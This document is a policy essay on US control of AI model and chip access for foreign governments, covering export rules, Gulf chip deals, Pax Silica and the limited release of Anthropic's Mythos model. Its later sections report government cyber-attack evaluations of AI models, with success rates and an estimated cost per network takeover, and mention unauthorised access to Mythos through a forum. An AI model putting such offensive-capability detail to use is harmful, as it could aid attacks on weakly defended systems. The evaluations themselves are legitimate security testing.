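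Fuhrmann has many more cases, but they raise a different doubt, because a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to sign civil agreements. China approved its weapons programme five days before it signed its first nuclear agreement with Moscow, so the agreement cannot have made China want a bomb, although the training that followed helped the programme.

Both men explain who receives help but not who later loses it, which is the larger difficulty in using their work to judge whether promises hold. Moscow recalled its experts from China in 1960, although the two countries still had the United States as a common enemy. The two men's findings help somewhat in predicting which governments a supplier will favour. They also suggest, as do the cases in this history, that money rarely decides who receives a military capability.

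### Control of the hubs

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman 2019) examines networks rather than pairs of countries. Many networks grow unevenly, so that a few hubs have most of the connections. Farrell and Newman argue that a state with legal authority over the hubs and suitable domestic institutions can watch what passes through them (the "panopticon effect") or deny an adversary access (the "chokepoint effect"). They tested the argument on the internet and on SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines weaponized interdependence more generally, as a condition in which an actor can use its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

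The requirement for suitable institutions is easy to overlook. US law clearly applies to American AI companies, but in its June 2026 order Washington had to stretch its export rules to cover the remote use of models, which it can do more easily next time.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) treats the June order as the closing of a chokepoint. It cites an index by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, in which the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI and produced all fifty of the top-ranked models. The hub here is a handful of products and the cloud services that deliver them. Private firms own it, and they earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and do not want to lose it, but the June order overrode that preference. A developer's logs also allow the surveillance that Farrell and Newman described, although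 a state able to read them would have to choose between watching a user and cutting that user off.

Woodward and Rogoyski expect coercion to drive customers away. Clayton and colleagues (2026) model this mathematically in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. Governments first decide how far to protect themselves, by subsidising a home alternative or restricting a foreign service. A dominant state then threatens to withdraw the service and demands concessions, which can't exceed the harm its target would suffer from losing access. In the simplest version, every country abandons the foreign service completely, and all of them are worse off than if no state could make such threats. A dominant state that can bind itself to limited demands keeps its customers and ends up with more power than one whose threats have driven them away.

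In their model, a supplier's power also rises steeply as it nears total control of an input. A supplier with 95% of an input is much stronger than one with 85%, because the extra 10% available elsewhere may be enough to keep a medium-sized economy going. A fairly modest alternative to American AI models could therefore be worth a lot to allied governments as a whole.

The theory needs some care when applied to AI because its main example is payments, where each bank benefits if other banks use the same system. A British agency gets no such direct benefit when a Japanese one uses the same model. But economies of scale are strong in AI as well, since foreign customers help pay for training runs that a small country could not afford. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* similarly concludes, without the mathematics, that American leverage will last only while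 the capability gap remains large and allies find the terms credible enough to stay.

### A worked example

The numbers in this model are an illustration, not an estimate. A supplier state can make a one-off gain g by cutting off a recipient, for example by winning a concession or denying it a dangerous capability. It loses income r at once and influence worth v in every later year. It values each year's influence at a fraction δ of the previous year's, so the future influence is worth vδ + vδ² + vδ³ and so on, which adds up to v·δ/(1−δ). The supplier cuts off access if

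g > r + v·δ/(1−δ)

If r = 10 and v = 5, the future influence is worth 45 at δ = 0.9, so g must exceed 55. At δ = 0.5 it is worth only 5, so g only has to exceed 15. The lower δ might describe a government that expects to lose office soon or thinks its technical lead will not last.

The formula assumes that influence never comes back. If the recipient forgives the supplier after two years, the supplier loses only 5δ + 5δ², and the results change a great deal:

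| Weight on the following year (δ) | Gain needed if influence never returns | Gain needed if influence returns after two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 55 | 18.55 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 13.75 |

A patient supplier is therefore much more likely to keep its promise if it expects a cut-off to do lasting damage. Observers disagree about whether the June order did such damage. Lawfare saw a loss of trust that would be difficult to repair, while the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* found that trust between European and American cyber specialists remained strong after years of working together. Both may be right about the people they describe, but a supplier that notices only the specialists will expect another cut-off to do little damage.

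For the recipient, a substitute is worth p·L·s·b a year as insurance against a cut-off, where p is the yearly chance of a cut-off, L its length in years, s the share of the lost benefit that the substitute recovers, and b the yearly benefit of access. With L = 0.5, s = 0.6 and b = 100, the substitute is worth 1.5 a year when p is 0.05 and 15 when p is 0.5. If it costs 5 a year, the recipient should build it once it estimates the yearly chance of a cut-off at more than one in six. A single alarming episode could raise a government's estimate above that threshold, although one episode is weak evidence of the true yearly chance.

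The two calculations affect each other, because a recipient that insures itself with a substitute makes a cut-off less harmful but also somewhat more likely. If the substitute halves the supplier's influence, v falls to 2.5, and at δ = 0.9 a gain of 32.5, rather than 55, is enough to justify a cut-off.

The value of s depends heavily on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski report British and American government tests of Kimi K3, an openly available Chinese model released in July 2026. On a simulated company network with 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5, a ratio of about 0.6. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack only once in ten attempts, against six or seven for the strongest closed models. In a separate test of 41 browser-engine flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which the best closed models achieved about twenty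 times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so Kimi K3 may be closer to the versions that ordinary customers get. *Sovereign AI* (2025), which models national AI policy as a planning problem, adds that spending on models achieves little if a country's data or computing power lags behind. A government that buys only one of these may have an s close to zero.

Insurance alone rarely justifies building a rival frontier developer. In an interview with Leicht that Reed (2026) introduces, the cost for a group of allied democracies is about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. Even with p at 0.5, and with L and s unchanged, the group would need over $830 billion a year in benefits from American models for insurance alone to justify that cost. It might have other reasons to build a rival, such as industrial growth.

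### What the model leaves out

The model treats the supplier as a single actor with one set of gains and losses. In practice, the developer loses most of the income, while a president may get credit for looking tough. Officials who do not bear r may ignore it. Congress's anger over the Quebec Agreement had nothing to do with trade revenue, and no plausible value of v would have reassured the senators who thought Britain could not keep secrets.

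These theories also leave out the fear of leaks, which gives the supplier a reason to stop sharing. That reason can become much stronger overnight if somebody discovers a spy or a way around a model's safeguards. The supplier then sees a cut-off as prudent, while the recipient, which may have done nothing wrong, sees it as a broken promise.

Rival suppliers reduce the harm a cut-off would do, and so reduce the supplier's influence over the customer. Competition may make a supplier more careful, as Clayton and colleagues would expect, but a supplier that thinks it will soon lose the customer anyway has less reason to hold back. The model does not show which effect is stronger.

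The most important thing these theories leave out for AI is probably that the capability becomes outdated within months. An outdated Soviet missile was still useful to China, but an AI supplier can break the spirit of its promise by not offering the next version. A six-month interruption may also cover most of the time that a new model gives defenders an advantage.

### Ways to make a promise firmer

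A supplier has reasons not to bind itself too tightly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure other countries about its use of powerful AI. The paper warns that the ability to make such commitments might help adversaries coerce the United States, and it recommends concentrating on reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty.

States have tried treaties and statutes, with mixed results. Congress authorized the 1958 nuclear agreement with Britain, but it had ended most nuclear sharing in 1946, and it later wrote Turkey's exclusion from the F-35 into law. For AI there are only proposals and weaker instruments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a treaty under which only states with certified regulation of frontier AI could import advanced chips, and a joint project in which the United States and its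 allies would train frontier models together. Under such a treaty, a recipient would at least know what it had to do to keep its access. A regulation is easier to undo. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the Biden administration's rule of January 2025 favored eighteen close allies and the Trump administration rescinded it in May. Leicht had hopes for the Tech Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States, which has since stalled.

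Woodward and Rogoyski want supplier states to publish their criteria for restrictions, consult allies in advance, exempt allied defenders and offer remedies. Published criteria seem the most achievable. They would not stop a government determined to restrict access, but a recipient could see whether its own conduct put its access at risk.

Notice periods also have precedents, including one in the 1958 nuclear agreement. In February 2026, after a quarrel over contract terms, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave most of them six months to switch, as Fried describes in an essay for the Hudson Institute. The June order, which concerned a supposed danger, gave foreign users no notice. A supplier that fears misuse will not want to give the suspected user six more months, so notice protects a recipient best in disputes over money or policy.

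Mutual dependence has worked where the recipient controlled something that the supplier could not quickly replace. Britain had uranium ore in 1947 and a submarine base in 1962. In AI, Woodward and Rogoyski point to the Dutch company ASML, which leads in the machines that print advanced chips, and to Taiwan's chip factories. Few governments have anything comparable, and one that threatens to withhold such an asset may prompt its customers to seek other suppliers. Joint ownership would create mutual dependence deliberately. AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University, describes a European partnership whose members would share the costs and decisions of developing frontier AI and be guaranteed access to it. Sweden, for instance, could contribute low-carbon electricity and research talent. States have shared smaller scientific projects on such terms, including the nuclear institute at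 Dubna, but no group of governments yet owns a frontier model.

The remaining possibility is to leave a copy with a third party. Software companies sometimes deposit their source code with an agent, who releases it to the customer if the company goes bankrupt. A developer could likewise deposit model weights, with instructions to release them to a recipient government after an unjustified cut-off. Nobody appears to have tried this with a frontier model. An agent in the supplier's country would have to obey the supplier state's orders, and sending the weights to an agent abroad might need an export licence. The parties would also have to agree on who decides that a cut-off was unjustified, protect the copy from theft and replace it whenever a new model came out.

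## AI chips and data centres abroad, 2022–2026

In January 2025, the United States published a rule that would often have required a licence to send model weights to an agent abroad, but it never enforced the rule. Most of the rule was about chips, because Washington first set conditions on foreign AI through hardware. A few companies design nearly all the best AI chips, and officials can count and inspect chips much more easily than software.

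On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. BIS said it aimed to limit China's ability to buy such chips and to manufacture chips critical for military advantage. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with slightly modified chips that it could still sell to China.

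BIS closed that gap a year later by changing how it measured chips. It also suspected that Chinese buyers were getting chips through other countries, so it extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). These included the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, which both wanted to build large AI industries and now needed American permission to get the chips.

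### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The official explanation, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was that advanced models could help people make chemical or biological weapons, attack computer networks and carry out mass surveillance, but could also bring large benefits if vetted organisations ran them under secure conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, then relaxed the requirement by different amounts for different countries.

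Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) counts 18 exempt allies, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, and about 120 countries whose purchases were capped. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could buy nothing.

Even buyers in the 18 allied countries had to meet conditions. Under the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a buyer had to be located in one of these countries, and it and any parent company had to be headquartered in one. The buyer also had to certify that, without American permission, it would not pass the chips to anyone outside the group or rent them to an outsider for training the most powerful closed models.

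BIS measured the caps in total processing performance (TPP). For a given chip, this is roughly the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it has a TPP of about 990 × 16, or 15,800. Dividing the rule's limits by that figure gives them in chips:

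| Limit in the Diffusion Rule | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Buyers in the 18 allied countries: certificate goes to BIS | 253 million | 16,000 |
| Basic allocation for a capped country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One approved national company in one country, by the end of 2027 | 5.1 billion | 320,000 |

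The basic allocation of 50,000 chips, running at 40% of peak speed, could perform 10^26 operations in about 58 days. The rule controlled the weights of closed models trained with more operations than that. A buyer with only the small-order allowance of 1,700 chips would need more than four and a half years to perform as many. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so the caps mainly restricted a country's ability to train frontier models or serve very large numbers of users.

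A company could exceed the country's basic allocation if BIS approved it as a "validated end user". Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes two forms of this status. Universal status let companies from the United States and the 18 allies build data centres in most of the world. They had to keep at least three quarters of their AI computing power within that group and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside it. National status was for companies from other acceptable countries.

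Data-centre operators with either status had to meet the standard the US government uses for its most sensitive unclassified cloud data, screen staff, protect their buildings and report to BIS. Three of the security conditions, which also determined where certain companies could store controlled weights, would not have applied until January 2026.

The licence requirement for weights covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published the weights. BIS could adjust this threshold. The requirement extended to some models trained entirely outside the United States, if the developer had used chips under American control. An Indian company that trained such a model in India on Nvidia chips would have needed American permission to send the weights to Brazil. It would also have needed permission if it had only fine-tuned someone else's controlled model.

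Hosted access fell outside the weights control, so the June 2026 order had to rest on a broader reading of export law.

### Objections, and a rule left unenforced

Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were outside the top tier, including Poland, a NATO ally that hosts American troops. Israel and Switzerland were also in the capped group. The European Commission expressed concern the day the rule was published, and argued that selling the EU chips without limits was in America's economic and security interest. The tiers also divided the EU's single market, since a German company would have needed permission to pass its chips to a Polish one. Nvidia attacked the rule as overreach that would drive customers to competitors.

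These objections had some force. Capping Poland's purchases did little to stop smuggling to China beyond what licence checks on suspicious buyers could do. But the rule gave recipients a published list of what they could get and what they had to do to get more, which they have rarely had. A capped country could double its basic allocation by signing a security agreement with Washington.

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". President Trump began a Gulf tour in Saudi Arabia the same day, with chips as a main topic. Fixed caps would have limited what he could offer there, which may explain the timing better than European complaints do.

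The rule stayed in the regulations after the announcement. The head of BIS told enforcement officials not to apply it, and BIS formally rescinded it only on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). For a year and a half, the control on model weights remained law but had no effect because of this instruction, and another instruction could have revived it.

No general system replaced the tiers at first. The older licence requirements for about 40 countries continued. On the day of the announcement, BIS warned that companies risked breaking American law if they used Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative. It also warned data centres worldwide about training models for Chinese companies. Otherwise, the administration negotiated with governments one at a time.

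### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Trump continued to Abu Dhabi, where the American and Emirati governments announced a data-centre campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies building there. The UAE could have imported up to ten times as many chips each year as its basic allocation under the Diffusion Rule allowed over three years, and the chips would have been more powerful than H100s.

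The chairman of G42 is the UAE's national security adviser, and American officials had long worried about the company's links with China. G42 had removed Chinese equipment and sold Chinese investments before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

Licences came slowly and covered much smaller quantities. Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration. The Trump administration had licensed it in September to send the equivalent of 60,400 more. These quantities are equivalent to roughly 6,800 and 19,000 H100s. Later in November the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, Nvidia's newest chips at the time. That was about a third of the 100,000 a year in the reported understanding.

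Saudi Arabia got the same allowance of 35,000 chips for Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Humain and Nvidia had spoken of several hundred thousand chips over five years when they announced their partnership in May 2025, beginning with 18,000 GB300s. The authorisation was therefore more than enough for the first phase but covered only a small part of the five-year total. Both Humain and G42 had to meet security and reporting requirements.

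| | Announced or reported in May 2025 | Licensed by the end of November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UAE | Up to 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s for G42; for Microsoft, the equivalent of about 82,000 A100s in all |
| Saudi Arabia | Several hundred thousand chips for Humain over five years | Up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain |

These figures are the most that the licences allow companies to ship, and actual deliveries may be lower. American law keeps individual licence records confidential, so outsiders mostly rely on what companies disclose. Microsoft's figure of 21,500 counts equipment already in place, so it is more informative than most of the larger figures reported.

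In July 2026, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the UAE into a group of countries made up mostly of close American allies. UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, can now receive advanced AI chips without a licence. So can Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries. Anthropic is not among the exempt companies. Other companies in the UAE, including state-owned ones, still need a licence or a place on the approved list.

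BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's controls on re-export, its investments in the United States and its help during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026) reports that the UAE had also reaffirmed a promise to match its own data-centre projects with investment in American ones. The UAE therefore gained access partly through investment and military support, which do not make chips in Abu Dhabi safer from theft.

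G42 and its subsidiary Core42 received approval for only 270 days, expiring on 6 April 2027 unless BIS announces otherwise. To stay approved, they must either become "U.S. companies" or apply again. It is unclear how G42, which is chaired by the UAE's security adviser, would become a U.S. company, but the condition gives Washington a say in its ownership as well as its security. BIS has promised to decide applications within 30 days but has not defined how the process will work, according to National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

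For the most powerful chips, the July change also depended on a BIS statement that it would not enforce the licence requirement against approved recipients. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) points out that this statement appeared in the rule's introduction, while the amended regulation itself created a licence-free route only for a less powerful category. The November 2026 rule kept the general requirement for the UAE and the exception for approved organisations.

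The terms for the UAE became looser between 2023 and 2026, so the Emirati case has so far contradicted the idea that suppliers provide something and then restrict it. If G42's approval lapses in April 2027, the company will keep the chips it has. Saudi Arabia received no comparable upgrade in July, so Humain still depends on licences.

### Selling the whole system

Trump signed an executive order in July 2025 creating the American AI Exports Program. The program promotes complete packages, in which a group of American companies offers a foreign buyer chips, data centres, models, security and applications together. The government helps with diplomacy and may help with finance. It asked for comments on the program's design that autumn, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025).

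According to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*, the Commerce Secretary decides which packages qualify after consulting the departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office. The programme's website is meant to connect sellers with "trusted foreign buyers". Under the call for proposals in the Federal Register (2026), companies could apply from 1 April to 30 June 2026 and were promised a decision within 60 days of a complete application.

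Approval of a package does not replace an export licence. The government can withdraw its backing, refuse a licence for the next shipment or restrict the models in the package. On 12 June, while companies were still submitting proposals to sell American models abroad, it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. A buyer considering a package that month had good reason to ask which parts would still work after a similar order. The chips would still work, at least if the buyer owned them and had staff to run them.

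OpenAI announced OpenAI for Countries in May 2025 as an extension of Stargate, its American data-centre project, and said it would coordinate with the US government. It offered to help partner countries build data centres, adapt ChatGPT to their languages and public services, and set up funds for local start-ups. In return, partners would invest in the wider Stargate network.

The first partner was the UAE, where G42 is building a one-gigawatt site for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, with the first 200 megawatts planned for 2026. A partner government can inspect such a site, tax it and apply its own data-protection law, but hosting the site does not give it the weights of OpenAI's closed models. If OpenAI leaves or the US government orders it to stop, the host still has the building, the power supply and perhaps the chips, depending on who owns them. If it keeps the chips, it could use them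 to run an openly available model, including those OpenAI has published since August 2025.

### What a supplier can do to chips already delivered

An AI chip does not normally need authorisation from its manufacturer to run. In July 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in a chip it sold in China, and the company replied that its products have no kill switches. As with the F-35, a buyer's dependence on continued support is a better-documented problem than a kill switch.

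Nvidia could stop supplying new versions of its drivers and firmware, the software that connects programs to the chip and controls its basic functions. The old versions would keep working, but nobody would fix new security flaws, and software written for later versions might not run. The company could also withdraw its engineers and refuse to replace broken parts. If 5% of the chips in a data centre failed each year and the owner had no spares, about 86% would still work after three years (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). By then, competitors with access to new chips would probably have gained much more than the owner had lost through breakdowns.

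The United States can also change the legal conditions on delivered chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule that did so. Under the rule, foreign data centres need American authorisation to rent out more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, even if the chips were installed before such rentals were planned. Sellers must warn new customers that a later change of use could require authorisation.

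The threshold of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of peak speed, that many chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. They are therefore far fewer than a company would need to train a frontier model, but enough to run one for many users. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among linked sites. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

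Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, and those that fail to get one may lose access to future American chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that a seller who cannot get enough information about a data centre's customers must assume they include such customers. The US government still cannot switch off a foreign data centre that ignores the rule, so the threat of losing future chips works best against companies that plan to expand.

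BIS has trouble enforcing any of this if it does not know where the chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some means of verifying their location. One proposed method needs no satellite receiver. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature proves which chip answered, and the delay limits how far away it can be:

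distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres per second. If a chip's answer to a server's message arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. An operator can make the chip look farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make the answer arrive sooner than the signal can travel. Several servers in different places can narrow the area down, though hardly enough to distinguish two buildings on either side of a border. The method also fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret key.

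Location checks would mainly help against smuggling. A chip in Malaysia would pass the check even if a customer in China were using it over the internet, so the November rule relies on customer records instead.

A more drastic proposal is a chip that needs a new digital permit every few weeks and slows down or stops without one. This would give the supplier nearly as much control over a foreign government's own hardware as it has over a hosted account. But anyone who stole the permit system's keys or blocked its messages might disable data centres in many countries at once. Few governments would willingly run hospitals or a tax office on such chips if Huawei offered a tolerable alternative without permits.

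### Pax Silica

The United States has also sought agreements with groups of countries. Pax Silica is an American-led partnership to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and software. KBS World's *Pax Silica* reports that eight other countries attended the partnership's first summit in Washington in December 2025. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its founding declaration, but the Netherlands and the UAE did not.

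By June 2026 the members of the Pax Silica consortium included the Netherlands, the UAE, India, Qatar, Germany and the EU, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). That month 35 countries signed a declaration on the opportunities of AI. Less than two weeks after the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, argued that governments should not see AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

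Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. The text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The signatories agree that protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is a shared task. They plan five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, AI adoption in important industries, supply chains, secure trading hubs, and AI security and resilience.

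The declaration comes closest to addressing model access in its opening lines, where the signatories recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies". This is a statement of principle, and neither the official summary nor the list of working groups gives a signatory any right to use an American model or to receive notice before losing access. A government could raise the matter in the group on security and resilience, but it would be asking for a new commitment.

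The signatories also want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and resist economic coercion. For Washington these phrases mainly concern China, though a British or Indian official could also apply them to American models. Erez Askal, head of Israel's National AI Directorate, spoke of "Collaborative Sovereignty", in which countries protect their independence through alliances, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. This is a reasonable aim for a country too small to produce everything itself, provided its allies keep supplying it.

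Signing did not exempt a country from new restrictions. On 16 November, the day after the ceremony, BIS released its rule on remote access to chips. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, which BIS grouped with Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil as places with an unusually high risk of diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if they file reports. The rule also bars Israel's chip designers from the easier "authorized" status open to designers from many other allied countries. Unless BIS had already approved an Israeli designer individually, the factory that makes its most advanced chips now needs an American licence to hand them over.

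## Restricted release of Mythos and the first foreign requests, April to early June 2026

Friendly governments needed only an account with an American AI company to use most American models, and American chip controls did not stop them from buying one. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page document on the abilities and risks of its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not put the model on sale, so buying an account did not give governments access to it. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published such a document for a model that customers could not buy.

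Anthropic withheld Mythos from general sale because attackers could have used it to search for software flaws as easily as the software's makers could. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes it as a general-purpose model whose strength in cybersecurity comes from its skill at coding. A model that can understand and change complicated software can also find the flaws in it. The company claimed that Mythos had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's makers do not know about and so have not repaired.

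Withholding the model could only delay the spread of its capabilities. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have equally capable models within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without safeguards. Anthropic also admitted that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release, and knew of no other developer that had.

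### Who got Mythos, and on what terms

Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to the model so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. The 11 launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, which brought the total to the "roughly 50" it later reported. Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“* gives a total of about 40 that includes Amazon, Apple and Google, so that figure may be the number of additional organisations, misreported as the total.

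US government agencies also had access. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the users included the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA both protects American government networks and breaks into foreign ones, so other governments had some reason to wonder whether it would use Mythos only for defence.

Partners were supposed to use the model for defensive work, such as scanning their own code, and Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry. Partners had hosted access through Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one). It also offered up to $100 million in credits, enough for 800 billion output tokens. For most organisations,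 then, the obstacle was getting Anthropic's approval rather than paying for the model.

By early June, according to Anthropic, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The partners could now find flaws faster than anyone could check, report and repair them, so an organisation with few engineers would have gained much less from Mythos than a company like Microsoft.

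On the day of the announcement, a small group in a private online forum gained access to Mythos without permission, according to Lowenkron and Anderson in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*.

### What the British test found

Anthropic also gave UK AISI early access. According to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, the institute had been running the same cyber tests on AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos directly with earlier models. An outside comparison mattered because developers have an interest in describing their products as extraordinarily powerful.

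The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In the first, a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The second test simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the simulation, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

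Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens. At Glasswing's prices, before discounts, an attempt that used the whole budget would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on how many of the tokens the model read and how many it wrote. Three of the ten attempts succeeded, so each complete takeover would cost roughly $8,000 to $42,000, which many criminal groups could afford.

The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-run real one because it had no defenders responding to the attack, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The institute had also given Mythos access to the network and told it to attack. The institute concluded that Mythos could at least attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access, but could not say how the model would perform against strong defences. Mythos failed to complete a second simulation,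 of an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the result is weak evidence about whether it can attack industrial equipment.

Anthropic's lead on this test was small and brief. Around the end of April, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step attack in two of ten attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). That was one fewer than Mythos, a difference too small to show which model is better. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version of Mythos completed all of the institute's attack simulations in May. The institute had estimated in February that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and both companies' models had since considerably exceeded that trend.

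### Washington opposes a larger programme

In April Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to around 120, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). On 29 April an anonymous administration official confirmed to Bloomberg that the White House had told the company it disagreed with the proposal.

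Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026) gives two reasons for the opposition. Officials worried about misuse, and Anthropic's recent record did not reassure them. Besides the unauthorised access in April, the company had accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, at the end of March. Officials also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve more users without slowing the model down for US agencies. According to The Decoder, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who thought Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. The company had signed new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but the extra capacity would take time to arrive.

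Anthropic denied that it was short of capacity. A spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was discussing additional users with the government. Neither side published figures. Anthropic had a commercial reason to deny a shortage, and the capacity argument would have suited officials who simply wanted to keep the model for American use. Leicht had warned AI importers about this kind of shortage, which outsiders cannot verify.

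A foreign government could ease the first concern, for instance by accepting inspections or limiting how many staff had accounts. It could do nothing about the second, because even a completely trusted ally might have to wait if American agencies had priority whenever computing power was short.

The administration was in an odd position to claim priority because it had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Agencies still began testing Mythos after its release because, according to Axios, it was too powerful to ignore.

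### What the European Commission asked for

The European Commission, the EU's executive, was in contact with Anthropic within days of the launch. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier first cited a legal obligation to assess and reduce risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns* reports.

Germany's central bank warned in April that European governments needed to request access to Mythos to protect their financial institutions, according to Tech Brew's *AI access becomes diplomatic currency*. The warning was reasonable. When a Glasswing partner repairs widely used software, European users of that software get the repair too, but nobody outside a bank is likely to scan the programs it has written for itself. JPMorganChase could use Mythos to scan its own programs, but apparently no European bank could.

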